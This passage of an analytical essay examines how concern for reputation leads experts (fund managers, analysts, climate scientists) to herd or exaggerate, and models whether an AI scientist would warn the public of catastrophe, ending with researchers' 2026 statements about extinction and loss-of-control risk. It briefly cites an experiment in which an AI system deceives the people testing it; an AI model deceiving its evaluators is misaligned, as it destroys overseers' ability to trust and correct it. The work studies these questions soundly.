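Only three of these figures (4.5, 5.5 and 2.7) are statistically significant, and all three concern managers who trailed the market. They support the weaker claim in Keynes's sentence. Among young managers with equally poor results, those with unusual portfolios were more likely to lose their jobs.

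The estimates count against the stronger claim that being wrong in company is safer than being right alone. A conventional young manager who trailed the market by 5 points saw his risk of dismissal rise by 8.6 points. A 35-year-old with unusual industry holdings who beat the market by 5 points saw his risk rise by about 0.4 points, because his good result offset most of the 2.0-point penalty for being unusual. This comparison is rough because it combines estimates from two separate calculations, but the gap is wide.

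One would expect a penalty for unusual choices at equal performance if able people tend to make the same mistakes, but not if their mistakes are independent. In the Scharfstein–Stein example, the penalty was also larger after a failure than after a success. The estimates for industry holdings follow that pattern, though the figures for success are too uncertain to be strong evidence.

A more mundane explanation is that a company that sells a "growth" fund has promised its customers a certain style of investing, and they may object if the manager does something else. Fidelity's Magellan fund, run by Jeff Vinik, beat 80% of growth funds in 1995, but the press criticised his heavy holdings of technology shares that year and his move into cash and bonds the next. He left in 1996. An article in *The New York Times* blamed his troubles more on his methods than on his returns. An employer can enforce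 a promise to customers without inferring anything about the manager's ability, and Hirshleifer and Teoh list such sanctions separately from reputation.

Younger managers behaved as if they knew about the penalty, whatever the reason for it. They held more conventional portfolios and took less risk of their own than older managers did. This fits Avery and Chevalier's prediction that managers herd early in their careers, and goes against Prendergast and Stole's prediction that young managers act impetuously.

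### Analysts, newsletters and economists

Stock analysts are easier to study than fund managers because they publish earnings forecasts, which can be compared with the average of other analysts' forecasts (the consensus) and, soon afterward, with the company's actual earnings. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found much the same pattern among analysts that Chevalier and Ellison had found among fund managers. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, at equal accuracy, over bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

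An analyst who wants to see other people's forecasts first can be expected to publish late, but so can a beginner who has more to learn from them.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record of accuracy or a larger employer. Bold forecasts were also more accurate. So senior analysts are probably bolder partly because they have better information, which would make them differ from the consensus even if nobody worried about reputation.

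Owen Lamont's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) used the economists' forecasts that *Business Week* collected each year. As forecasters grew older and more established, their predictions moved further from the consensus and became less accurate. Better information cannot explain bolder forecasts that were also less accurate. Lamont's explanation is that established forecasters can stand out with less risk to their reputations, or even improve them by doing so. Overconfidence that grows with age would look similar in the data.

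John Graham's *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (1999) comes closest to testing the Scharfstein–Stein model. Graham found that newsletters were more likely to follow the advice of Value Line, a prominent investment service, if they had a good reputation, if they had low ability, or if informative signals were strongly correlated. The last result is the one an information cascade does not predict, although newsletters with similar evidence would also agree more often without copying.

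In the model, a good public reputation encourages conformity and private confidence discourages it, and a long career can bring both. This may reconcile Graham's finding on reputation with the results on age, which show that older managers and analysts conform less even though they usually have better reputations.

### Evidence that analysts exaggerate their differences

All this evidence concerns how far experts' stated views are from the consensus. Herding means staying closer to the consensus than one's own evidence warrants, so an expert can be close to the consensus without herding. Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 a share. A junior analyst's evidence points to $1.02, and she publishes $1.03. A senior analyst's evidence points to $1.20, and he publishes $1.15. Her forecast is much closer to the consensus than his, but only he has herded, because he understated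 his disagreement while she exaggerated hers.

Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati devised a test for this that doesn't require seeing anyone's private evidence. Their test treats a forecast as honest if actual earnings are equally likely to exceed or fall short of it, which should hold even among forecasts above the consensus. If the senior analyst habitually publishes $1.15 when he believes $1.20, actual earnings will exceed his forecast more than half the time. If he publishes $1.25, they will usually fall short of it. For forecasts below the consensus, the directions are reversed.

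The test averages the results for the two groups of forecasts, which largely corrects for analysts' tendency to be optimistic. If every forecast is a few cents too high, those above the consensus will overshoot too often, which looks like exaggeration, but those below it will undershoot too rarely, which looks like herding. These two distortions roughly cancel. Unlike the clustering measures, the test also avoids mistaking shared information for herding. Analysts who have read the same report will publish similar numbers, but their forecasts should still be too high about as often as they are too low.

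In *Who Herds?* (2006), Bernhardt and his co-authors report that analysts do the opposite of herding, issuing forecasts that overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Chen and Jiang reach the same conclusion by other methods in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*. They find that analysts on average give their private information too much weight, especially when their forecasts are more favourable than the consensus.

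These results contradict the prediction that experts shade their reports towards what people already expect, at least for the average analyst. The average could hide a cautious minority, so the results are still compatible with the finding that employers dismiss bold beginners more readily. But they weaken the usual inference from that finding, which is that beginners stay near the consensus to protect their reputations. Inexperienced analysts may stay near it because they have less information that would justify departing from it.

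The tests also don't show why analysts exaggerate. They may want to look able, as in the anti-herding models, or they may overrate their own research. Another possible explanation is that employers reward optimism. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but that among equally accurate forecasters, the optimists did better. When an analyst's firm had underwritten the company's shares, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more. This incentive should lead analysts to forecast above the consensus or stick to it, which fits Chen and Jiang's finding about favourable forecasts.

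Contests give analysts a further reason to stand out. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, treat analysts as competing for places on an annual "All-star" list and for advancement within their own firms. In data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were behind partway through the contest were more likely to become bolder than those who were ahead. The effect was stronger among inexperienced analysts, even though Hong and colleagues found them to be the most conventional. An analyst who is losing gains nothing from matching the leader's forecast, so beginners' caution may depend on whether they have a position to protect.

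Companies announce their earnings every few months, so an analyst soon builds a record that anyone can check. The theory predicts that experts herd less when evaluators can score them often. Analysts may therefore be a poor guide to experts whose predictions take decades to resolve.

### A laboratory test with two-coloured balls

Unlike field researchers, an experimenter can control what each person knows. In the experiment by Meloso and colleagues, each ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core, either blue or orange. A participant acting as an expert saw the shell and reported a colour. The evaluator saw the report and the core, and estimated the chance that the expert was well informed. The expert's pay rose with that estimate.

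Half the time, the ball came from an urn in which the shell always matched the core, which represented an able expert. Otherwise the shell was equally likely to be blue or orange, whatever the core. In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue, and in others 80%. To keep things simple, the expert could lie only by reporting an orange shell as blue, the expected colour. Ninety-four people played 64 rounds each.

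In theory, honest reporting by experts can be stable as long as no more than 75% of the cores are blue. Once the participants had some practice, they chose to report honestly 49% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue, and 37% of the time when 80% were. Honesty fell, as the theory predicts, but lying was more common than honesty even at 60%, where honesty could have been stable. The evaluators' average estimates of the chance that the expert was well informed, which should start at 50%, help to explain this.

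| | 60% of cores blue | 80% of cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answer, right | 54 | 56 |
| Expected answer, wrong | 35 | 30 |
| Unexpected answer, right | 59 | 59 |
| Unexpected answer, wrong | 15 | 17 |

An expert who saw an orange shell in the 60% rounds could expect an estimate of about 44 if she reported it and 42 if she lied, so honesty was slightly better for her. In the 80% rounds she could expect 35 if she told the truth and 45 if she lied.

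An error damaged an expert's reputation much less when the expert had given the expected answer. This resembles Keynes's weaker claim, but the reason is different, because each round had only one expert and so nobody to share the blame. Evaluators knew that some reports of "blue", the expected answer, were lies, so a mistaken one was weaker evidence that the expert lacked information. Evaluators rated experts highest when they gave the unexpected answer and were right, which is the reverse of Keynes's stronger claim.

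The evaluators judged conventional mistakes more harshly than they should have. In the 80% rounds, experts lied so often that a mistaken "blue" revealed little about them. Meloso and colleagues calculate that it deserved an estimate of 44, but evaluators gave it 30. In this setting, the error gave experts less reason to herd than they would have had with evaluators who reasoned perfectly.

When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a computer that believed every report, honesty rose from 49% to about 66% in the 60% rounds. It hardly changed in the 80% rounds, where lying was still advantageous.

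The participants also differed from one another more than the theory allows. About 41% of the experts lied most of the time in both kinds of round, and only 15% switched between honesty and lying as the theory predicts. Another 30% mostly told the truth in both, even when it cost them money. Experts earned only about €36 on average, and people might lie more readily to protect a career. But a theory in which experts care only about reputation leaves out the many people who dislike lying. The experiment also tests only the influence of a prevailing belief, not whether able people's tendency to err together makes dissent more damaging to a reputation.

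### Climate scientists and the least dramatic answer

Climate research offers the closest precedent for scientists who must decide whether to warn the public. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because the panel found no adequate basis in the published literature for estimating it. The same year, James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, argued in *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise* that his colleagues were failing to convey the danger of a much larger rise.

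Hansen described what he called the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 Mercer, a glaciologist, warned that burning fossil fuels could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate. Hansen recalled that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer, although it was not obvious who was right. He also believed that scientists who played down the dangers of climate change were more successful at getting research funding. If Hansen was right, Mercer's critics gained standing decades before anyone could know the answer. Dissenters in the models likewise lose reputation before the outcome is known.

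This is one man's recollection, and Hansen was himself well known for giving warnings. He gave no figures on grants or promotions. He also thought reticence might come from the scientific method, since success in science depends on scepticism.

In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues reviewed studies that compared earlier projections, particularly the IPCC's, with what happened later. They concluded that scientists had underestimated several important changes and overestimated others less often. They also examined how scientists had handled possible ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Their explanation is that scientists value restraint, dispassion and moderation, so they see dramatic conclusions as less scientific and demand more evidence for them.

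The record is thinner than it may look, because climate assessments contain only a handful of projections that share many of the same assumptions, while Bernhardt and his co-authors could compare large numbers of forecasts with results. One mistaken assumption about ice can make several projections too low at once, even if no scientist was reluctant to give higher ones.

If the bias is real, its direction counts against the simplest reputational explanation, which is that experts move towards whatever people already expect in order to look competent. Once her colleagues expect severe warming, that motive should lead an expert to overstate a mild result as readily as it once led her to understate a severe one. But Brysse and colleagues describe a pull towards the less alarming answer whatever people expect. A norm against drama would produce that pull, and so would the fear of seeming biased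 in Morris's model of an adviser. Climate scientists had good reason for that fear, because their opponents had accused them of alarmism for two decades.

Norms and reputation are also hard to separate because scientists enforce their norms partly through reputation. A young glaciologist may leave out a frightening estimate because she thinks good science requires it, or because she has seen how colleagues talk about people who publish such estimates. An anonymous survey would help to tell these motives apart. If she gave the estimate there, she had been leaving it out to protect her reputation, because a norm she believed in would have restrained her in the survey too. Neither Hansen nor Brysse and colleagues had evidence of this kind.

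Scientific caution explains how the IPCC handled the evidence it had better than concern for reputation does. The panel treated ice flow as it did because it required published evidence, and it openly stated what it had omitted, which someone hiding a private opinion would be unlikely to do. Concern for reputation may have made individual scientists slower to produce and publish the estimates the panel lacked, but the evidence for that is mainly Hansen's memory of how people treated Mercer.

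## A scientist deciding whether to warn the public about advanced AI

A scientist who studies advanced AI may face a choice like the one John Mercer faced over the Antarctic ice. In the models' terms, the state is whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe if developers carried on as planned. Her private signal is her own evidence, such as an unexpected test result or an argument her colleagues have not considered. Her evaluators are the peers who review her papers, her employer, her funders and the public.

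The following example puts invented numbers into formulas that Ottaviani and Sørensen used for investment managers. The arithmetic and the application to AI are not theirs, and the numbers are not estimates of what AI researchers believe.

### A warning that is probably wrong

Suppose that scientists' signals are independent, that half of scientists are able (θ = ½), and that an able scientist's signal is right 80% of the time. The field gives the danger a 20% chance of being real, so out of 1,000 such dangers, 200 would be real. A scientist who does not know her own ability would get a worrying signal about 130 of the real ones and 280 of the 800 false ones. A worrying signal therefore raises her belief that the danger is real from 20% to 130/410, or about 32%.

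The scientist can either warn the public or reassure it, and evaluators take silence as reassurance. If they also take her statement at face value, her reputation will end at 0.62 if she proves right and 0.29 if she proves wrong. A warning has a 32% chance of proving right, which gives her an expected reputation of 0.39. Reassurance has a 68% chance and gives her 0.51. Warning would lower her expected reputation by 0.12, so she reassures the public, although she is more worried than her colleagues.

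Once evaluators expect scientists to reassure them whatever the evidence, reassurance leaves her reputation at 0.50, and a warning still lowers it by 11 points. As in the earlier examples with independent errors, she would have to be 65% sure before she warned the public.

### Why society would want the warning

By weather forecasters' rule, a warning is worth acting on when the chance of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth as much as the damage it would prevent. People should take it whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

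If people believe the probability of harm is 32%, a precaution is worth taking when the harm it would prevent is more than about three times its cost. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 billion and would prevent a loss of 40 billion. At 32%, it prevents an expected loss of 12.7 billion, so society gains 2.7 billion on average by adopting it. If the scientist keeps quiet and people still believe the probability is 20%, the expected loss is only 8 billion and they don't adopt the measure.

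The gap arises because a false alarm and a missed disaster both lower her reputation to 0.29, but the false alarm costs society 10 billion and the missed disaster 40 billion. Her reputation falls by the same amount because each error is equally good evidence that she is unable. A warning that is probably wrong can therefore be well worth giving to society even though it would probably damage her reputation. Better reasoning by evaluators would not alone close the gap, because they are estimating her ability, and the size of the disaster tells them nothing about that.

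If the harm is more than five times the cost of the measure, a public that shared the field's belief of a 20% risk would adopt the measure without hearing from her. Most catastrophes that people fear from AI would do far more harm than that. But the public may not know that the field puts the risk at 20%. It hears one scientist after another say that AI is safe, and if it concludes that the risk is negligible, her warning is useful whenever the harm is more than three times the cost.

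Silence also does more damage when many scientists keep quiet. Suppose ten scientists have studied the question and seven have worrying signals. Anyone who could see all ten signals would put the danger at 75%, high enough to justify a precaution that cost two thirds as much as the catastrophe. But all ten say AI is safe, so the field's estimate of the danger stays at 20%.

False alarms can make people ignore later warnings, so society has some reason to want caution too. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled this effect for weather forecasts and found that forecasters can do better by waiting for a higher probability than the basic rule requires before issuing a warning. The advantage was greatest when very confident forecasts were fairly common and users were moderately intolerant of false alarms.

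Suppose that in the AI example a precaution costs 1 billion and would prevent a loss of 10 billion. The scientist is 32% sure of the danger, so heeding the warning gains 2.2 billion on average. Suppose also that a separate danger of the same size will appear later, and that scientists will be 80% sure of that one, so heeding them will gain 7 billion on average. The early warning has a 68% chance of being a false alarm, but it is still worth giving unless a false alarm would make people more than about 45% less likely to heed the later one. The risk of weakening later warnings is a real reason for restraint, but only if there is a later danger to warn about, and there would be none after a catastrophe that nobody survived.

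### When nobody would be left to judge her

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Her belief is still 32%, and evaluators still take her statement at face value. The last column gives the belief at which warning becomes better for her reputation.

| What changes | Reputation if she warns | Reputation if she reassures | Belief needed to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 | 0.51 | 50% |
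| A catastrophe would leave no evaluator | 0.29 | 0.62 | None is high enough |
| People heed the warning and then call it a false alarm | 0.29 | 0.51 | None is high enough |
| People heed the warning and admit they cannot tell | 0.39 | 0.51 | 68% |
| No verdict ever comes | 0.39 | 0.58 | None is high enough |

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, or destroy the institutions that give scientists their standing, nobody will praise her for predicting it. Evaluators will judge her only if the danger turns out not to be real, when a warning earns her 0.29 and reassurance 0.62. Even if she is 90% sure of the danger, only the other 10% of cases affect her career, and a warning makes her look wrong in all of them. If she cared only about her reputation, she would therefore reassure the public unless she was certain of the danger.

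Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, describe a milder version of this. A policymaker wants to keep his job, and his evaluators can see how things turned out but not what he did. They would survive a crisis and could judge him for it, but if a crisis is unlikely enough, he neglects prevention and works on whatever will look good without one.

The result weakens if a real danger is likely to cause an accident that people survive before it causes one that they don't. If there is an even chance of that, the scientist should warn once she is 67% sure the danger is real. If the chance is only one in ten, she has to be 91% sure. In general, the probability she must assign to the danger is 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the chance that a real danger will become apparent while someone is left to judge her.

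How much a smaller accident helps her also depends on whether people see it as evidence of the larger danger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the same idea to legal liability. Because courts cannot make a company pay for a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure, the article suggests that when an AI system does a smaller harm that could easily have gone much worse, the people responsible should also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe they risked. Evaluators could likewise credit a scientist who had warned of a catastrophe when a near miss showed that she had a point. Without such accidents, people have little experience to learn from. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies can learn from experience to act together on overused shared resources, but that they misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophes.

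### When people act on the warning

A warning can look wrong later because people heeded it and prevented the disaster. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) says that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. Its example is a critic who cited 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never happened. One reason it didn't happen is that governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut ozone-destroying substances.

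Suppose that developers heed the AI scientist's warning and their precautions work, so no catastrophe happens whether or not the danger was real. If evaluators count that as a false alarm, her reputation always falls to 0.29, and warning is not worthwhile however sure she is of the danger. If there is only an even chance that developers will heed her, she needs to be 67% sure of the danger for warning to be worthwhile. Such evaluators punish influential scientists most, because their warnings are likely to work.

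More careful evaluators would admit that they cannot tell whether she was right. But they would know that she had a worrying signal, which counts slightly against her ability in a field that thinks AI is probably safe, so they would put her reputation at 0.39. At her belief of 32%, this is as good for her as an ordinary verdict. A scientist who was 90% sure would do worse without a verdict, because a verdict would have given her an expected reputation of 0.58. She would still warn, since reassurance would give her only 0.32.

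Evaluators may be able to check whether a warning was right by finding out what would have happened without the precaution. Chemists could measure the ozone layer without waiting for skin cancers to appear. Developers who restrict an AI system after a warning could test an unrestricted copy in a closed environment. They would learn whether the warning was right about that system, but not about more capable ones.

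In other circumstances, an expert may welcome the loss of evidence. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara, 2019) models an expert whose advice affects how much people later learn about the truth. For example, a referee who rejects a good paper may keep it so obscure that nobody questions his judgement. Similarly, if a scientist's warning stops an AI project, nobody will find out whether the project was safe. She can't then be shown to have raised a false alarm, but this protection helps her little in a field where most people think AI is safe, because a warning counts against her there even if it is never proved wrong. The protection matters more where most people already expect a catastrophe.

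### When the warning has no date

A scientist may have evidence that advanced AI is dangerous without knowing when a catastrophe would come. If she gives no date, evaluators can never say her warning has failed, but they may never confirm it either. When they don't expect to learn whether she was right, warning the public leaves her reputation at 0.39 and reassuring them raises it to 0.58, whatever she privately believes.

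Giving a date could make this worse. Suppose she thinks the catastrophe, if it comes, is equally likely in any of the next twenty years. If she says it will come within five, she has an 8% chance of being right, and if evaluators count a missed deadline as an error, her expected reputation falls to 0.31. A scientist who has decided to warn therefore protects her reputation better by being vague about the date, even though no one can then ever confirm that she was right.

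Each year without a disaster also makes a warning riskier for a scientist's reputation. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, show how a run of successes lowers people's estimate of a risk and, under plausible conditions, leads them to take less care. Twenty-four space shuttle launches had succeeded before the Challenger exploded in 1986, and estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure had ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

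Suppose that if AI is dangerous, there is a 5% chance each year that the danger becomes visible. After ten quiet years, the field's estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous falls from 20% to 13%. A scientist who then gets a worrying signal puts that chance at only 22%, and warning the public lowers her reputation by 19 points instead of 12. Some of this change is justified, because the quiet years are evidence that AI is safe. But the inference would be wrong if the danger came only from systems more capable than any used during those years.

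The public may become more complacent than experts. In Benoît and Dubra's model, an expert can tell people her best estimate but not how much evidence lies behind it, so they react more strongly to good news than she does. Suppose that experts and the public both put the risk of an accident at 10% each time someone deploys a new system. The experts' estimate is as firm as if they had seen ten accidents in 100 trials, while the public's is only as firm as if it had seen one in ten. After twenty deployments without an accident, the experts put the risk at 8.3% and the public puts it at 3.3%.

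### When the field expects a warning

Concern for reputation can hide good news as well as bad. Suppose the field puts the probability of danger at 70%, and a scientist gets a reassuring signal. She lowers her own estimate to 56%, so a warning is still more likely to prove right than a reassurance. Her expected reputation is 0.47 if she warns and 0.43 if she reports what her evidence suggests, so she joins the warners and her reassuring evidence stays hidden.

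In both fields, the public statements only repeat what scientists already believed. A member of the public who does not know what a field's scientists believed at the start could easily mistake a hundred such statements for a hundred separate findings.

The reputational incentives are nearly symmetrical, but the damage may not be. A fall in belief from 70% to 56% changes the right decision only if the harm is between about 1.4 and 1.8 times the loss from taking the precaution. If the harm is ten times that loss, people should take the precaution either way. Even if seven out of ten scientists had reassuring signals and all ten reported honestly, the probability of danger would still be 16%, above the 10% at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. Suppressed reassurance does more harm where the precaution causes a very large loss, such as giving up a technology that would have saved many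 lives.

The protection that Camara describes becomes valuable here. If the scientist's warning stops the project, nobody can expose the warning as a false alarm, and her reputation rises to 0.55 because the field expected her to warn. If she reassures people, the project goes ahead and may prove her wrong, so her expected reputation is still 0.43. The advantage of joining those who warn grows from 4 points to 12.

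Camara also finds that a better reputation can make an expert less credible, which she calls the "Guru Effect". Suppose the field puts the danger at 60% and the authorities will stop a project once their belief reaches 80%. A warning from a scientist with a reputation of 0.5 would raise it to 74%, so the project would continue and its outcome would show whether she was right. A warning from a scientist with a reputation of 0.9 would raise it to 83% and stop the project. If both receive reassuring signals, the less eminent scientist does better for her reputation by reporting hers honestly. The eminent one thinks the danger is only 31% likely, but her expected reputation is 0.91 if she gives a false warning and 0.89 if she is honest.

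### How a real scientist differs

A real scientist cares about more than her reputation. If she thinks that AI may kill people, she will want to prevent that, and if she cares enough, she will warn the public instead of staying silent. In the original example, she loses 12 points of reputation by warning. Suppose that, if the danger is real, her warning has a one in ten chance of preventing the catastrophe. She will warn if preventing it is worth more to her than about four times the difference between a reputation of zero and a perfect one. Most people would probably value their family's lives above that. If her warning has only a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, preventing it must be worth about 38,000 times that difference for her to warn.

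Concern for the outcome therefore weakens the argument a great deal for scientists with influence and much less for others. It also weakens the argument when a catastrophe would leave nobody to judge the scientist, but she then has to care roughly twice as much, because she loses 23 points by warning.

Her influence may be smaller than it looks, because other people could also give the warning. Benoît and Dubra describe an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia, where operators did not check the temperature gauges before a tank blew up. They suggest the operators were careless partly because they knew many other safeguards would also have to fail to cause an accident. In the same way, a scientist may leave the warning to her colleagues. If one warning is enough and nine others each have an independent 20% chance of giving it, hers is needed only 13% of the time. Benoît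 and Dubra also argue that elected officials have an incentive to underinvest in preventing unlikely disasters, so even a warning that reaches them may change nothing.

Some people tell the truth even when they can expect to lose by it, as many did in the experiment by Meloso and colleagues. Suppose that 30% of a field of 1,000 scientists always report their signals honestly and the rest always say that AI is safe. If the danger is real, about 195 scientists will warn, and if it isn't, about 105 will. Someone who knew the share of honest scientists could tell from the count whether the danger was real, even though most of the field was hiding its evidence. But about 195 scientists would also warn if there were no danger and 56% of the field were honest, so the count shows very little without an independent measure of honesty.

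If colleagues can rerun an experiment, such as one in which an AI system deceives the people testing it, publishing the evidence removes most of the problem. But the evidence has to be strong before a warning becomes the safe answer. To raise the field's estimate of the danger from 20% to above 50%, a finding must be more than four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The scientist's signal in the example is less than twice as likely. The part of her case that worries her most may also be a judgement about systems that nobody has built yet, which no one can check.

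Giving her probability instead of a yes or no would help the public a good deal but, in this example, would not help her reputation. She would say that the danger is 32% likely, which nobody could mistake for a claim that catastrophe is coming. The public needs only that number to decide on a precaution. But evaluators know that the field starts at 20% and that a scientist with a reassuring signal would say 12%, so saying 32% reveals a worrying signal as clearly as a warning does. Saying 32% therefore gives her an expected reputation of 0.39, while saying 12% gives her 0.51. Her reputation would gain only if evaluators stopped judging her signal and instead scored her probabilities over many questions.

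Scientists who know how able they are will be tempted to exaggerate when they report probabilities. Ottaviani and Sørensen show in *Reputational cheap talk* that experts who know their own ability overstate their beliefs if evaluators expect truthful reports, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. In the AI example, an able scientist would put the danger at 50% after a worrying signal and 6% after a reassuring one. A scientist who knew she was unable would learn nothing from her signal and stay at 20%. Reporting 20% would reveal that she was unable, so she would say 50% or 6% instead.

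This may be one reason why, as *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology observes, scientists often hesitate to tell decision makers how uncertain they are. The article adds that a very hesitant statement can do harm if people disregard it in favor of others' overstated claims. A scientist who says 32% may lose the argument to colleagues who say 50% or 6%, some of whom know less than she does.

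Finally, a scientist may have several audiences that expect different things. Suppose her university colleagues put the danger at 20%, a group that funds safety research puts it at 70%, and neither will ever learn the truth. Her reputation with her colleagues is 0.39 if she warns and 0.58 if she reassures. With the funders, it is 0.55 if she warns and 0.43 if she reassures. If she cares about both audiences equally, her average reputation is only 3 points lower when she warns, compared with 19 points lower if she cares only about her colleagues. If she gives the funders more than about 60% of the weight, she does better by warning.

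Having two audiences can therefore remove the penalty for a warning, but it does not make her honest. None of those four figures depends on her signal, so she would give the same answer if her evidence had been reassuring. Scientists who depended mostly on the university would say that AI was safe, and those who depended mostly on the funders would say that it was dangerous. The public would hear a debate that was not based on any scientist's evidence.

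## Whether AI researchers have held back warnings to protect their reputations

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that people who put off worrying about AI are waiting until it is no longer embarrassing to worry, rather than waiting for better evidence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute that studies how to keep such systems under control.

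### Smoke in the room

He starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. When students sat in groups of three, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. If students in groups of three had each responded as often as those who were alone, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups.

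In Yudkowsky's explanation, nobody wants to look panicky, so each student stays outwardly calm while checking how the others react. Each then takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm ends this because everyone hears it and knows that leaving won't look foolish, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. He thinks AGI will never have such an alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is close.

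The fear of looking panicky is a concern for reputation, but the other part of his explanation goes beyond the herding models. In those models B's agreement with A misleads nobody, whereas people in the smoky room take each other's feigned calm as evidence that there is no danger. A whole field could become calm this way without anyone hiding a belief.

Yudkowsky's evidence from AI itself is an anecdote. At a conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists offered answers, much less confidently than they had spoken before. He concluded that they had been saying what they thought they were supposed to say, partly to dampen hype. But he doesn't report what the two quiet panellists believed,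 so they may have been hiding a worry or may have had nothing to add.

He also suggests a test of one's own motives. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, but feels too uncertain to act, can imagine that everyone else gives the same figure and agrees on what to do. If acting would then feel much easier, he says, the hesitation was not about the date. But universal agreement would also be some evidence that the figure was right, so a person with no fear of embarrassment might find acting easier too.

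### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who runs the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, replied in the essay *Beyond Fire Alarms* (Grace, 2021). She uses the name "fear shame" hypothesis for the underlying idea that people take fewer precautions because they expect others to judge them for being afraid. She accepts that this probably happens, but doubts that it keeps people from acting until an alarm goes off.

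Alarms often fail to make people act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang and people surrounded by actors stayed where they were. Grace thinks people more often escape danger by talking to each other. Somebody asks whether that is smoke, somebody else sniffs the air, and concern grows if no one can think of a harmless explanation. She points out that scientists raised concerns about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA in roughly this way, without any one event settling the matter.

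In Grace's account, a person who speaks early risks embarrassment but makes speaking less embarrassing for the next person. Eventually the worried people form a group whose approval makes up for everyone else's disapproval. Grace expected warnings to build up gradually, whereas Yudkowsky expected people to stay about as uncertain as they were until very near the end.

Grace also questions whether embarrassment is the cause. Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't from a fire. They thought it was steam, smog or, in two cases, a "truth gas". In an earlier study by Darley and Latané, people reacted less to an emergency when they had company, even if their companions couldn't see what they did, so saving face cannot explain everything. People may just dislike standing out. Grace says she would find it similarly hard to wear a cape in public, which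 has nothing to do with fear. A calm group may also sometimes be right, since several people have more evidence than one.

If Grace is right, researchers can make a warning less risky to their reputations without waiting for certainty. A researcher who points to a published result stakes less on her own judgement than one who says that AI frightens her. It also helps if somebody eminent goes first. Grace thought Stephen Hawking's concern about AI was more like a fire alarm than the program AlphaGo's victory at Go was, because Hawking took responsibility for judging the danger.

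### What researchers have said about speaking out

The most direct testimony comes from Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he had heard the same people express fear in private.

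People who want to sound sensible are protecting their reputation for good judgement, so Coxon's account is close to what the theory predicts. But the account is second-hand, and the post names nobody whose public and private statements could be compared. Executives may also soften their warnings because of investors and lawyers. And Coxon describes people toning down their warnings, which is more like forecasters shading their numbers towards the expected value than like B hiding his evidence altogether.

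He also gives other explanations in his account of the two companies. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Those people have no strong fear to hide. At Anthropic, he said, people understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". Competition would still drive them even if they could all speak without risk to their reputations.

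Several researchers backed him within days. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, though he called the risk from present models low. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

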